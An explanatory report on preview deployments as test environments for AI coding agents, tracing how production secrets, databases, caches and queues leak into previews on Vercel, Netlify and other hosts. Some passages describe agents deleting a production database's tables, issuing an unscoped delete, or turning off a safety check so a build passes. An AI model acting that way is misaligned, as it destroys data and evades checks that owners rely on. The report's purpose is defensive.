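# Preview deployments as a test environment for AI coding agents, and how they reach production

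## What is a preview deployment, and how do coding agents use one?

A preview deployment, or preview, is a temporary running copy of a web application. A hosting platform builds the copy from a proposed version of the code and gives it its own web address, where people can try the changes before the public gets them. The public uses production, the live version of the application, which has real data, real users and working credentials. Developers have used previews to review one another's work since about 2015. Coding agents, which are AI systems that change a program's code to carry out a written task, now depend on previews too. An agent needs somewhere to run its code, and the person who set the task usually wants to see the result before approving it.

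All of this assumes that a preview is separate from production. The code is always separate, but whether the customer records, stored files and payment processing are too depends on how the application is set up. The preview looks the same on screen either way.

### A ticket shop and its parts

A small, hypothetical online shop sells concert tickets and has 2,000 customers. Its database holds their names, email addresses and orders. It keeps the tickets as PDFs in a file store, which is rented disk space that the shop's code reaches over the network. A payment company charges customers' cards, and an email company sends the shop's messages. Each company has given the shop a key, a long string of characters that the shop's code sends with every request. Anyone who has the key can make requests in the shop's name. The shop also has a job, which is code that runs on a timetable without a visitor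 triggering it. Every morning, the job looks in the database for unsent concert reminders, sends them to customers, and marks each one as sent. There are currently 40 unsent reminders.

The shop's code is in a repository, a folder of files. The program Git records the folder's history as a series of commits, each of which is a set of changes. To try something, a developer starts a branch, a separate line of commits that doesn't affect the main line. The developer pushes the branch from time to time, which uploads its new commits to the service that hosts the repository, such as GitHub or GitLab. Customers get the code on the production branch, usually named `main`. Changes usually reach that branch through a pull request (GitLab calls it a merge request), a proposal to merge another branch into it. Each pull request has a page where colleagues can read the changed lines and comment on them.

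A hosting platform prepares the code in a repository to run in a step called a build. It fetches the code, installs the libraries that the code depends on, and produces files for visitors' browsers and, in most applications, server functions. A server function is code that runs on the platform's computers when a request comes in. In the ticket shop, the page with the Buy button is a file that goes to the browser, while a server function charges the card and writes the order into the database. A deployment is a finished build that the platform has put online.

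The server function needs the address of the database and the two keys. Developers generally keep these out of the code because, as van der Voort (2016) explains in *GitLab 8.12 Released with Cycle Analytics and Global Code Search*, keys in a repository end up on the machine of everyone with access to it, and one insecure machine is enough to expose them. Instead, the platform supplies them as environment variables, or settings, which are named values such as `DATABASE_URL`. A setting that gives its holder access to something, like the payment key, is a secret. The code contains only the name of the setting, and the value determines which database the code reaches. A second copy of the shop's code will therefore work on the same 2,000 customer records as the first if it receives the same value.

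### From a push to a preview address

Suppose a developer starts a branch called `seat-map` to add a plan of the concert hall. According to *Environments*, a page in the hosting company Vercel's documentation, Vercel by default creates a preview deployment when the developer pushes a commit to any branch other than the production branch, opens a pull request, or deploys from the command line without the option `--prod`. Vercel builds the branch's code and posts the state of the build in a comment on the pull request. Colleagues then follow a link to the running copy, try it and ask for changes, and each further push triggers a new build. Once they are satisfied, somebody merges the pull request. Vercel then makes a production deployment from the merged code and switches the shop's public domain to it.

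Each preview of this kind has two addresses, described in Vercel's *Accessing Deployments through Generated URLs*. The commit address always leads to the code of one commit. It joins the project's name, nine random letters and digits, and the short name of the account or team, so for the ticket shop it might begin `ticketshop-k3x9q2m7a-acme`. The branch address replaces the random characters with `git` and the branch name, as in `ticketshop-git-seat-map-acme`, and leads to the branch's newest deployment. A reviewer who returns to the branch address may therefore find a different version of the program, while one who keeps using the commit address may approve code that the developer has since replaced.

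Older deployments also stay online at their commit addresses for as long as the team's retention rules allow. If the second push to `seat-map` had a bug in how it writes orders and the third push fixed it, the faulty copy stays at its own address, and anyone who follows the old link and places an order triggers the bug again.

Netlify, another hosting company, calls its previews Deploy Previews. By default, it builds one when somebody opens a pull request or when an agent run (one task given to a coding agent, from the prompt to the proposed change) alters a file. Each pull request has its own address, which for number 42 would begin `deploy-preview-42--ticketshop`. This address returns a "Not Found" error until the first build has finished, then shows the latest successful build of that pull request, much as Vercel's branch address does. Each deployment also has a permanent address that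 begins with the deployment's identification number, and the contents at that address never change.

Two kinds of production deployment on Vercel can be mistaken for previews. The first is a new project's initial deployment, which always goes to production, even from a side branch and without `--prod`. Vercel says this is so that every new project can receive a public domain right away. An agent that creates a project and runs the plain deploy command, expecting a preview, therefore puts the application into production. The second is a staged production deployment, which a team builds from the production branch and checks at a generated address before assigning the public domain. It looks like a preview to the person checking it, but it runs with production settings, and Vercel warns that testing it can reach production services and data.

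When a pull request comes from a fork, which is someone else's copy of a public repository, Vercel requires a team member to authorize the deployment first. Vercel says this protects sensitive project information, which implies that a preview may contain some.

### Where previews came from

Before hosting companies offered previews, an open-source tool called Fourchette created them on Heroku, a platform that runs applications for developers. According to Rainforest QA's *Your new best friend for isolated testing environments on Heroku*, Fourchette copied the whole Heroku application whenever somebody opened a pull request. It updated the copy at each new commit, deleted it when the pull request closed, and made another if the pull request reopened. The copy had the same plans as the original for add-ons, which are databases and other services rented through Heroku, and Rainforest QA warned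 users that they would pay for each one.

Heroku then took up the idea itself, publishing *GitHub Pull Request Apps Public Beta* on 26 March 2015. On 19 May, it announced Review Apps, temporary test applications for every pull request, "complete with fresh add-ons" (Heroku, 2015). Heroku removed each one as soon as the pull request closed. The feature left beta on 18 April 2016 (Heroku, 2016). Netlify introduced Deploy Previews on 20 July (Netlify, 2016), and GitLab followed with its own Review Apps on 22 September. Van der Voort credited the idea to Heroku, and to Fourchette before it, and labelled GitLab's feature experimental because it did not yet delete environments that were no longer needed.

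The products are similar, but they differ in what they copy. Each Heroku review app got new add-ons, including a new database if the application's database was an add-on. Netlify, writing for people with "websites and frontend applications", offered a new address for every pull request. The deployment at that address is a complete copy of a site that consists only of files, but an application with a database is harder to copy. GitLab's *Getting started with Review Apps* calls a static website the simplest case and says that starting a temporary instance with all the services it requires "is not a trivial task".

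Since then, platforms that began with static sites have started hosting whole applications. Vercel reported in June 2026 that a growing share of its customers run databases and server code on its platform alongside their pages. A preview of such an application could share a good deal with production, including its database. On Heroku, too, a newly created app can use existing data. *Set up Heroku review apps for pull requests* (2026), a guide for developers of GOV.UK, the British government's website, describes a setup in which each pull request gets a "brand new Heroku app" so that the reviewer can see the change "with live data".

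### One agent run, from prompt to publication

According to Vercel, coding agents triggered fewer than 3% of deployments on its platform at the end of 2025 and more than half by June 2026. These figures include both production and preview deployments. Vercel says agents use deployments because an agent that has written a feature needs a place to run it and check the output, which in practice "means it needs a URL".

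Netlify's Agent Runners product lets a person start an agent from the project's control panel. Suppose the ticket shop runs on Netlify and its owner wants to let customers choose how many days before a concert their reminder arrives. The owner types the request, picks an agent from a menu (currently Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Google Antigravity, Meta Muse and OpenCode), and chooses a mode. In Ask mode, the agent reads the project and answers questions but cannot edit files, run commands or deploy anything. In Build mode, the default, it changes code and produces a preview.

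The agent works on a new branch, which Netlify creates automatically from the production branch unless the owner selects another starting point. The prompt doesn't specify when the reminder should go to a customer who chooses nothing, so the agent can stop and ask. The owner can answer, skip the question and let the agent decide, or send a new instruction. While the run waits, it uses no credits, the units Netlify bills this work in.

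After the agent changes the code, Netlify builds the branch and shows the Deploy Preview beside the prompt on the owner's screen. It is an ordinary preview with an address that begins with `agent-` and the run number, and the owner can send the link to a colleague if the project's visibility allows it. The Code tab shows which files the agent changed. If the new menu on the reminder page has the wrong default, the owner types another prompt and checks the preview again.

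The owner may also find that the preview lacks a setting, such as a key for a new service. After somebody adds it, Netlify can redeploy the run, which rebuilds the preview from the same code changes with the new settings, without running the agent again. The preview can therefore behave differently after a redeploy, for instance because it now uses a different database, even though the Code tab shows no difference.

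To publish a change in a project connected to GitHub, the owner opens a pull request from the run, and merging it into the production branch puts the change live. A project without Git has a Publish button, which anyone with publishing permission can press. Netlify offers these options for runs that ended as "Done" or "Failed", but if the owner stopped the run halfway, it withholds them until a further session completes. The number of runs a team can have in progress at once, across all its projects, ranges from one on the free plan to 50 on the enterprise plan, so a busy team may have dozens of previews online that no one has looked at yet.

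Netlify promised in its *Agent Runners* announcement that "Nothing touches production until you approve." This is true of code, because the agent's commits stay on their own branch until someone merges them or presses the Publish button. It is not necessarily true of data, because the preview has to run before approval so that the owner can decide whether to approve it. If its `DATABASE_URL` holds the address of the production database, an order the owner places while testing the preview is saved among the real orders, even though the pull request is still open. Netlify also promised that agents see only what they need and that API keys stay hidden. This limits what the agent can read, but a server function in the preview can still use a payment key that the agent has never seen.

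The human decision at the end is one product's design choice. Vercel advertises that an agent on its platform can generate code, open a pull request, get a preview address, check the output and ship to production, "all without human intervention". If a team works this way, only the agent inspects the preview.

### How other agents run and test their work

Most current agents do some of their testing before any hosted preview exists. They use a development server, which runs the application on the developer's computer or on a machine rented for the agent. Claude Code does this in its desktop app. According to Anthropic, Claude starts the server, opens the application in a browser pane, takes screenshots, clicks on elements, fills in forms, and fixes the problems it finds. By default, it checks its work this way after every edit. Claude needs a person's permission the first time it acts on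 an outside website, but not to act on the local copy. A hosted preview has an address on the public internet, so it should count as an outside site under these rules.

Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, gives each of its cloud agents a virtual machine (a complete simulated computer) with a desktop, mouse and keyboard. Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* announced this on 24 February 2026. The agent starts the application on this machine, clicks through it, and attaches screenshots and video to the pull request. Cursor recommends these for checking a change quickly without fetching the branch. A reviewer who relies on the video sees only the steps the agent chose to record, but a person can also take over the agent's desktop and try the program directly.

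In OpenAI's Codex, a person and the agent can look at a page together. According to OpenAI's *In-app browser*, this works for local development servers and public pages that need no login, and the person can attach a comment to a particular button or area for Codex to act on. A hosted preview would therefore work only if it is open to the public without a login. Codex can also work in a container, an isolated workspace on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* says that ordinary environment variables remain available there for the whole task, while OpenAI removes secrets before the agent starts work. The agent would therefore still have access to a payment key that someone entered as an ordinary variable instead of a secret.

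Vercel's own agent reviews pull requests without using the preview. According to Vercel's *Code Review*, it runs tests and type checks (automatic checks that the pieces of a program fit together) in a sandbox, an isolated machine created for the review. Vercel says the agent can also create and delete environment variables, trigger deployments and delete storage through its chat window, but a person must approve its plan each time.

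An agent that tests on a local development server can also affect production. Like a hosted preview, the server needs settings such as a database address, and Vercel's `vercel env pull` command copies a project's environment variables into a file on the developer's machine. If that file contains the production database's address, any test orders the agent places go to the production database before anyone has pushed a commit.

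### What is new in a preview, and what is shared

The table goes through the ticket shop part by part and describes the usual case on platforms like Vercel and Netlify. Both let a team give previews different settings from production, but someone has to set those up.

| Part of the shop | What a new preview has | What makes it separate from production |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The version on the branch | The platform does this every time |
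| Web address | A new one | The platform does this every time |
| Server functions | New instances (running copies), with the branch's code | The platform does this every time |
| Database with 2,000 customers | Whichever database the preview's setting names | Someone creates a second database and enters its address for previews |
| File store with the tickets | Whichever store the setting names | Someone creates a second store with its own key |
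| Payment account | Whichever account the key belongs to | Someone enters a key for the payment company's test mode, which accepts requests without moving money |
| Email account | Whichever account the key belongs to | Someone enters a test key, or directs all mail to one internal address |
| Other secrets | The values that the team assigned to previews | Someone issues separate values with narrower rights |
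| Reminder job | The branch's version of the code | Nothing of its own: the 40 unsent reminders are rows in the database, and they go out through the email account |

The platform automatically separates only parts of the program, so the team must separate customer and payment data itself. Production values can end up in previews, and a job whose code is new and harmless may work through the real production list. Some services partly automate this separation, for example by creating a database branch, which is a writable copy of the database, for each preview.

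### Three causes of a leak

In this report, a leak is any route by which a preview reads or changes production data, acts on real people or outside services, or exposes a secret or personal data. The term covers data entering production as well as information getting out, so it includes a test order recorded among real orders and an email sent to a real customer. It also includes routes that a team has opened on purpose, some of which are harmless. For example, GOV.UK's reviewers are meant to see live data, and a preview that reads this data does no harm where it is text that anyone can read on the public site. The same connection would be much harder to defend if it could change the data or read a table of customers.

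Code running in a preview can cause a leak without anyone triggering it. Suppose the owner's new reminder feature is half finished, and the preview's settings contain the production database address and the working email key. When the preview starts the morning job, the job finds the 40 unsent reminders and sends them, even if the unfinished code gets the wording or the day wrong.

Ordinary use of a preview can also have real consequences. If the preview uses the production payment key, a reviewer who tests the checkout by filling in the form and pressing Buy will trigger a real charge, even if the code is correct. Agents run such tests more often than people do, and an agent that tests the checkout after each of ten edits may place ten orders.

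An agent can also reach production data through its own tools. Cursor lets a team connect its cloud agents to databases and outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of attaching tools to an AI system, and OpenAI offers Codex plugins for Render, a hosting platform, and Neon, a database service. An agent connected to the production database this way can delete the 40 reminders with one command. This stretches the definition, since the preview's code isn't involved, but it belongs here because it happens during the same agent run. A team that finds the 40 rows missing also cannot tell from the database alone whether the job, the reviewer's clicks or the agent's command deleted them. A separate database for the preview protects the reminders from the job and the reviewer's clicks, but not from an agent that has the production database password.

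## How does a preview come to hold production settings and secrets?

A hosting platform stores a list of settings for each project and copies some of them into each deployment it makes. The ticket shop's most important setting is `DATABASE_URL`. Its value looks like `postgres://shop:PASSWORD@live-db/tickets`, which contains a user name, a password, a database server's address and the name of one database. Whether a preview receives this value depends on its scope, the set of environments (production, preview, one branch, local development) that get it.

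### How the platform chooses a value

On Vercel, one setting can have several values. According to Vercel's *Environment variables*, a person who adds a value selects the environments it applies to: Production, Preview, Development (the developer's own computer) or a custom environment that the team names. A Preview value applies to every branch except the production branch, unless the person limits it to a single branch. Vercel uses a branch's own value for its previews if there is one, and the general Preview value otherwise.

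Suppose the shop has a production database and a test database of invented customers. A developer is drawing the plan of the hall on the `seat-map` branch, and an agent is adding the reminder menu on the `reminder-days` branch. The table shows which database each branch's preview uses under three configurations of `DATABASE_URL`.

| Values entered on Vercel | Preview of `seat-map` | Preview of `reminder-days` |
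|---|---|---|
| The production database, for both Production and Preview | Production database | Production database |
| The production database for Production, and the test database for Preview | Test database | Test database |
| The production database for both Production and Preview, and the test database for the branch `seat-map` | Test database | Production database |

With the configuration in the bottom row, the agent's branch has no value of its own, so its preview opens the production database. The developer could miss this by testing only `seat-map`, seeing invented customers, and concluding that the shop's previews are safe. Agents often start each task on a new branch, for which nobody has yet entered a value. It is therefore safer to make the test database the general Preview value and add exceptions for particular branches.

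Netlify has more layers of settings. A team can use shared settings for all its sites, while site settings belong to one site and override shared ones. Either kind can have different values for different deploy contexts, Netlify's name for environments such as production and Deploy Previews. A value for a named branch overrides the value for Deploy Previews, and a branch name can end in an asterisk, so `release/*` covers every branch that begins with `release/`. The configurations in the table would have the same results on Netlify.

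A team can also put settings in `netlify.toml`, a configuration file in the repository, and these override the ones in Netlify's dashboard. According to Netlify's *File-based configuration*, the file's settings for a deploy context override its general build settings, and settings for a named branch override both. Because each branch has its own copy of the file, an agent can change the settings for its preview's build by editing the file, without access to the dashboard.

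### When the build and the server functions get different values

The settings in `netlify.toml` apply only during the build, and server functions get their values from the dashboard. Suppose the dashboard has the production database's address for all contexts, and someone tries to protect previews by writing the test database's address into `netlify.toml`. A build script will connect to the test database, so a developer who checks the build will find the right address. But in the preview, the server function that saves the shop's orders will still connect to production. Netlify also recommends the dashboard for sensitive values, such as a database password, to keep them out of the repository.

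On its Pro plan and above, Netlify lets a team limit a setting to certain parts of the system, such as builds or functions. (Netlify calls these limits "scopes", which is a different use of the word.) A site setting overrides a shared one only in the parts it covers. In an example from Netlify's documentation, a setting called `GREETING` has a shared version and a site version limited to builds. In production, the build gets "aloha" from the site setting, while functions get "hello" from the shared one. If the shared setting were a `DATABASE_URL` pointing to the production database, a site setting that supplied a test database only to builds would leave every preview's functions connected to production.

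Builds on Vercel can also contain values from the wrong environment. Next.js, a framework for web applications, copies any setting whose name begins with `NEXT_PUBLIC_` into the files it builds for the browser. Turborepo, a build tool for repositories that contain several projects, saves time by reusing files from earlier builds. It doesn't check whether a setting has changed before reusing a build unless its configuration file lists that setting. Vercel warns that Turborepo can therefore reuse a build made with another environment's values. If the shop kept the address of its order service in a `NEXT_PUBLIC_` setting, a preview could send orders to the production service even though every value in the dashboard was correct.

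### Defaults that give previews production values

By default, Netlify gives a setting the same value in all deploy contexts. If the owner of a shop enters the production database's address and the live payment key when the shop opens, every later preview gets both. An agent's preview may also lack a key for a new service, which the owner then adds. If the owner enters the live key, the preview can use the real service after the next redeploy. If the owner enters a test key, the preview is safe, but production will have the test key too once the change goes live, and the feature won't work for customers. To avoid both problems, the owner has to enter a separate value for each context.

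Vercel has users choose which environments get a value, and they can easily choose both production and preview. In one example in Vercel's *Managing environment variables*, the two share a single `API_URL`, set through Terraform, a tool that creates cloud settings from a file. Sharing the address is harmless if the service there only supplies concert dates, but if it also saves orders, previews can add orders to the production database without having its password. Another example on the same page gives `DATABASE_URL` to production alone. Vercel also lets a team moving from another platform paste in a file of settings at once, and advises checking the environments for each setting before saving.

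Integrations, which connect a Vercel project to outside companies such as database providers, can add settings to the project automatically. When a team rents a database through Vercel's marketplace, the database's settings go to the environments the team selects for the connection. A custom environment gets the provider's preview value if there is one. Otherwise it gets the default value, which production may also use.

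Someone who creates a custom environment, perhaps called `staging`, can also fill it by importing another environment's variables. If they import from Production, the new environment starts with the shop's real database and working keys, which is why Vercel advises reviewing imported values. Custom environments usually last longer than previews, but an agent can deploy its branch to one with `vercel deploy --target=staging`. According to Supabase's *Vercel Integration*, a branch named `staging` runs with the Preview settings until someone creates a custom environment and assigns the branch to it.

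A new Vercel project's first deployment always goes to production, so it also gets the production settings. Suppose the owner creates a second project so that an agent can try out a redesign, and enters the production database for Production and the test database for Preview. The agent runs the plain `vercel` command from a side branch, and this first deployment uses the production database. Running the same command again creates a preview that uses the test database, so anyone who repeats the steps to investigate won't reproduce the problem. The owner could avoid this by deploying an empty page before entering any production values.

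A staged production deployment has production settings because Vercel doesn't rebuild it before publishing it. When the team approves the deployment, Vercel assigns the public domain to it, so it must already have everything it needs to serve customers. A team can also publish an ordinary preview, which Vercel rebuilds with production values. The preview can use the test database until the team approves it, but nobody has tried the rebuilt version with production settings before customers start using it.

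### Why correcting a setting leaves old previews unchanged

On Vercel, a changed environment variable applies only to new deployments. If the owner discovers on Tuesday that previews have been using the production database and changes the Preview value to the test database, a preview from Monday will keep using production. Netlify's server functions also keep the values they had when they were deployed. Prisma's *Environment variables* describes the values on its hosting platform as "baked into the deployment", and Deno, another host, calls deployments immutable.

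Redeploying the branch creates a new copy with the corrected value, but Monday's copy stays online at its commit address. If an agent pushed ten commits on Monday, ten such copies may still be online, all connected to the production database.

Unchanging deployments are useful when something goes wrong in production. Vercel's Instant Rollback points the public domain back to an earlier deployment, which is faster than rebuilding. But the earlier deployment still has its old settings, so if the team has since replaced the database password, the restored shop won't be able to connect to its database.

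The owner can deal with Monday's previews by deleting them or by replacing the production password. Deleting a preview stops that copy but leaves the password valid, and the password may also be in a file on a developer's laptop. After an intruder decrypted some customers' environment variables in April, Vercel (2026) warned that deleting a project or account was not enough, because the exposed secrets might still give access to production systems, and told customers to replace the secrets first. Replacing the password also cuts off every old preview, including any the owner has forgotten.

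Vercel's *Rotating environment variables* describes how to replace a password without interrupting the shop. The owner creates a new password while the old one still works, enters it on Vercel, redeploys production, checks that everything works and only then cancels the old password. But some database companies, including Neon, MongoDB Atlas and Redis, cancel the old password as soon as the owner resets it, so the shop can't reach its database until the owner redeploys the shop.

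Vercel also recommends redeploying previews that are supposed to use the password, so that they don't stop working when the old one does. But if previews have the production password by mistake, and the owner enters the new one for both Production and Preview, redeploying gives the previews the new production password too. The owner should first give Preview the test database's address and then replace the production password.

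### Inheriting settings or starting empty

Laravel Cloud, which hosts applications written with the Laravel framework and several others, doesn't automatically copy any settings from production into previews. A team there sets up an automation, a rule that creates a preview when somebody opens a pull request. According to Laravel's *Preview Environments*, each automation has its own complete list of settings. For a Laravel application, the list starts with a newly generated `APP_KEY`, which the application uses for encryption, and all of the automation's previews share it. Laravel Cloud also supplies the credentials for any databases and other resources it creates for a preview. The team has to enter everything else, though people with the right permissions can look at the original environment's settings to see which names they need.

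Laravel Cloud automations created before 1 July 2026 may still pass on the original environment's settings, including its secrets, until someone upgrades those automations. As on Vercel, a change to the rules affects only new previews, but on Laravel Cloud a person can edit an existing preview's settings directly.

The main advantage of inheriting settings is that previews work immediately. If the ticket shop's previews started without any keys, checkout would fail until someone set up test accounts with the payment and email companies and entered the new keys. That may be a lot of work for an owner who only wants to see whether a menu has the right default. Starting without keys would also be pointless for a site that consists only of files and has no secrets.

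A missing payment key usually causes an error that the reviewer or agent can trace to a setting. But if the preview inherits the production key, the checkout works normally, and the first sign of a problem may be a charge on someone's card.

A preview that starts with no settings can still end up using production ones. Someone in a hurry can paste in the production values. On Laravel Cloud, values that the team enters override those that the platform supplies, so the pasted values take effect even when the preview has its own database. A missing value can also go unnoticed if the code has a fallback, such as connecting to the production database when `DATABASE_URL` is empty. Separate lists of variables for previews and production can also become inconsistent. Vercel's *Managing environment variables across environments* names missing variables as a common reason an application works in a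 preview but not in production, or the other way round.

Starting previews without any secrets is still the better default, because they then get a production secret only if someone enters it for them. A team can do much the same on Vercel by assigning its secrets to Production alone and adding separate Preview values as needed. On Netlify, it can enter the production secret for the production context only. Settings that give no access to anything, such as the shop's name, can safely be the same everywhere.

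### How code can tell where it is running

Some developers put both the live and the test keys in every environment and have the code select between them based on whether it is running in production. A common but unreliable way to detect production is to check `NODE_ENV`, a setting that many JavaScript libraries use to switch between a fast mode for finished applications and a mode with extra help for developers.

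`NODE_ENV` is often `production` in previews too. Next.js' *Non-Standard `NODE_ENV`* associates that value with any application built with `next build`, whoever will use it. The documentation for Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript on servers, recommends always using `production`. According to *Node.js environment variables*, the hosting company WordPress VIP sets that value in all its Node.js environments, including those for testing. If the shop's code selects the live payment key whenever `NODE_ENV` is `production`, it will probably do so in previews too.

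Vercel provides a better indicator, `VERCEL_ENV`. According to Vercel's *System environment variables*, its value is `production`, `preview` or `development`, and code can read it during the build and afterwards if the project's option for system variables is on. In a custom environment the value is `preview`, but `VERCEL_TARGET_ENV` contains the environment's name. Neither variable is likely to differ between a staged production deployment and the public one, since both are production deployments.

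Netlify's equivalent is `CONTEXT`. Netlify lists its values as `production`, `deploy-preview`, `branch-deploy` and `dev`, but sets it only for builds. In the Netlify forum post *NODE_ENV and CONTEXT environment variables are `undefined` in my functions*, gimyboya describes a problem this caused with keys for the payment company Stripe. The code was supposed to use the live key if `CONTEXT` was `production` and the test key otherwise. `CONTEXT` had no value inside a server function, so the code would always choose the test key, even on the public site, where customers could then order without paying.

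That mistake at least kept previews from using the live key. If the code had instead chosen the test key for `deploy-preview` and the live key otherwise, the missing value would have made previews charge real cards. Code that makes this choice should therefore use the live key only when it has confirmed that it is running in production. Another person in the thread got around the problem by creating a setting called `NETLIFY_CONTEXT` with a different value for each context. According to Netlify's *Functions API reference*, Netlify also passes each function an object with information about the deployment, including its context.

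Some of the settings that platforms provide to previews contain the production address. One of the few built-in settings available to a Netlify function is `URL`, which holds the site's main address even in a preview. If the reminder feature uses `URL` to build the link in its emails, a reviewer who clicks the link in a test message will land on the public shop and may place a real order without realizing it. Vercel's `VERCEL_PROJECT_PRODUCTION_URL` also holds the production address in every deployment, though its name makes this clearer.

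Even when the code correctly checks which key to use, the live key is still among the preview's settings. A bug can make the code select the wrong key, and an agent can rewrite the check because it is in the branch's code. Giving one variable, such as `STRIPE_KEY`, the live value in production and the test value in previews is safer because the preview never receives the live key.

A check can still be useful as a second safeguard. Convex, a company that hosts databases and server code, has a command that uploads an application's server code to whichever Convex deployment the key in `CONVEX_DEPLOY_KEY` belongs to. Convex's source code makes the command stop if it finds a production key in a non-production build, with an error message that reads in part, "This is probably unintentional." A developer who got this error asked about it in *Issue with deployment*, a thread on a Convex help forum.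 One reply gave an option that turns the check off, and the developer reported that it worked. A later message explained that using this option in a Vercel preview uploads the code to the production deployment on every pull request. An agent told to make a failing build pass could easily find the same option.

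## When does code in a preview change production data?

A preview changes production data when its code writes to storage that the live application also uses. A database carries out any permitted request that arrives with a valid password, even one from a branch nobody has reviewed. Suppose the ticket shop's owner entered the same `DATABASE_URL` for every environment, so the previews of both `seat-map` and `reminder-days` use the production database.

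### Test orders and faulty deletes

A reviewer opens the preview of `seat-map`, logs in as customer 1873, clicks seat F14 on the new plan and buys it. The server function sends the database this instruction in SQL, the language that most databases use:

```sql
INSERT INTO orders (customer_id, concert_id, seat)
VALUES (1873, 12, 'F14');
```

The code works as intended. But the live shop reads the same table to find free seats, so it now shows F14 as taken, and no customer can buy it until someone deletes the row. Each further checkout test blocks another seat. Test orders are hard to find later because they look like real ones, unless testers always use the same invented customer.

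On `reminder-days`, meanwhile, the agent adds a button that cancels the reminder for one order. For order 518, the button should run this statement:

```sql
DELETE FROM reminders WHERE order_id = 518 AND sent = false;
```

The agent leaves out the order number:

```sql
DELETE FROM reminders WHERE sent = false;
```

The first click deletes all 40 unsent reminders. The reviewer sees the reminder for order 518 disappear, as it should, and may approve the change.

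Some database tools block the simplest version of this mistake, a `DELETE` without a `WHERE` condition. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes such a check in Prisma 8, a tool that connects applications to databases. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) recommends a similar rule for production. It was published on the blog of Bytebase, which sells software that enforces such rules. The agent's statement would pass both checks because it has a condition, even though the condition is wrong.

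### A migration that breaks the live shop during review

A migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, can do damage before anyone opens the preview. Many teams run migrations as part of the build so that the database always matches the code. Prisma's *Deploy to Vercel* suggests this build command:

```json
"vercel-build": "prisma generate && prisma migrate deploy && next build"
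```

The middle step runs any migrations in the repository that haven't run on the database yet. The same page later recommends a separate database for previews. If a team copies the command without reading that far, every preview build will run its branch's migrations on the production database.

Suppose the developer working on `seat-map` wants a clearer name for the column that holds the seat, and adds this migration:

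```sql
ALTER TABLE orders RENAME COLUMN seat TO seat_label;
```

| Time | What happens on the branch | What happens in the live shop |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The developer pushes the code and opens a pull request | Customers can buy tickets |
| 10:02 | The preview's build renames the column | Every new order fails |
| 10:04 | The build finishes and the preview goes online | Every new order fails |
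| 10:30 | A reviewer orders a ticket on the preview without any trouble | Every new order fails |

The live shop is still running the old code, which tries to save each order's seat in a column called `seat`. PostgreSQL, the shop's database software, rejects the order with the error `column "seat" of relation "orders" does not exist`. The preview works because its code uses the new name. The list of production deployments won't show the cause, since the last one may be a week old.

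If `next build` fails after the migration has run, there won't be a preview, but the column will still have its new name. Deno runs a team's migration command only after a successful build, once for each database that the new version can connect to. That avoids changing the database for a failed build, but the migration can still change production if a successful preview build has the production database's address.

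Closing the pull request doesn't undo the migration either. The developer can rename the column back by hand, but Prisma records in the database which migrations it has run. Unless someone corrects that record too, Prisma will skip the rename when the team merges the branch, and the new live code will query a `seat_label` column that doesn't exist.

According to Madden, Prisma 8 runs a migration only if the database is at the exact version from which the migration starts. This safeguard would stop a migration written for a database with a different structure. But the developer started `seat-map` from the live shop's code, so the production database is probably at the right version, and the rename would go ahead.

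The team could run migrations only in production builds, but then the preview would look for `seat_label` in a database that still has `seat`, and the reviewer couldn't buy a ticket. Rocicorp's *Previews*, written for users of a data synchronization tool called Zero, recommends a sequence known as expand, migrate, contract. The team first makes an addition that the old code can ignore:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN seat_label text;
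```

The live shop keeps working, and previews can use the new column. The team then releases code that fills in both columns. After that, the team copies the old seats to the new column and switches the code to reading from it. The team deletes `seat` only when no running version needs it. On Vercel, old previews might still need it, as might any production deployment the team may want to roll back to.

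This turns one line of SQL into several releases, which is a lot of work for a clearer name. It also protects only the structure of the database, so a preview can still save incorrect data, such as the wrong seat.

Other commands change a database directly to match the code, without a migration file. Madden names `prisma db push` and `drizzle-kit push --force`, which developers are supposed to use only on development databases because they delete data that no longer fits. He describes an agent that was given a request about a single field and deleted 87 tables, because the project's settings file contained the production database's address. Madden works for Prisma and is promoting its new version, but he includes Prisma's older commands among the dangerous ones.

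### Caches, queues and login systems

A preview with its own database can still affect the live shop through a shared cache, a temporary store of results that the code wants to reuse. Suppose the live shop keeps ticket prices there in dollars, and the `seat-map` branch switches to cents:

```js
// Preview: saves the price in cents
await cache.set("price:concert-12", 4500);

// Live shop: expects dollars
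const price = await cache.get("price:concert-12");
```

Once somebody opens the concert's page on the preview, the live shop offers a $45 ticket for $4,500. The price in the database is still correct, so a developer who looks there won't find the error. The problem disappears when the cached price expires and returns the next time somebody opens the page on the preview. Giving each environment its own cache prevents this. Starting every preview cache key with `preview:` also works, as long as all the preview's code uses the prefix.

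A queue is a list of tasks that one part of a program adds and another part, called a worker, carries out. When a customer buys a ticket, the live shop might add a task to create the PDF. If the preview's worker uses the same queue, it may take that task:

```js
const task = await queue.take("ticket-pdfs"); // order 731, from the live shop
await makePdf(task.orderId);                  // the branch's unfinished code
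```

The customer then gets a ticket made by unfinished code, perhaps with no seat number. If the live worker and the preview's worker take turns, about half of the tickets will be wrong. The live worker may also carry out a task from the preview, such as one added when a reviewer tests a "Cancel concert" button there. Each environment therefore needs its own queue, even if the previews have a separate database.

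Login code in a preview can also change production accounts. Suppose a preview shares the production database, and its branch converts each person's stored password to a new format when they log in. A reviewer who logs in to the preview with a real account may then be locked out of the live shop, because its code can't read the new format. A separate database prevents this, but it doesn't protect accounts stored by an outside company. An agent testing the "Delete my account" button would delete a real account there unless the preview used a test version of the login service.

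### File stores that come with the platform

Some platforms provide storage that needs no address or password in the project's settings. Netlify Blobs, for example, stores files and other pieces of data, and gives a site's server functions access automatically. The ticket shop could keep its PDFs there. According to Netlify's documentation, the function that the code uses to open a store determines whether previews share it:

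```js
const shared = getStore("tickets");
const separate = getDeployStore("tickets");
```

`getStore` opens a store that all the site's deployments share, including previews. If a preview runs `shared.delete("order-518.pdf")`, it deletes the customer's real ticket, although the file may take up to a minute to disappear everywhere. `getDeployStore` instead opens a store that belongs to one deployment. Netlify's documentation presents the shared store as a way to test previews with production data, but warns that a branch's deployment could delete files that the live site needs.

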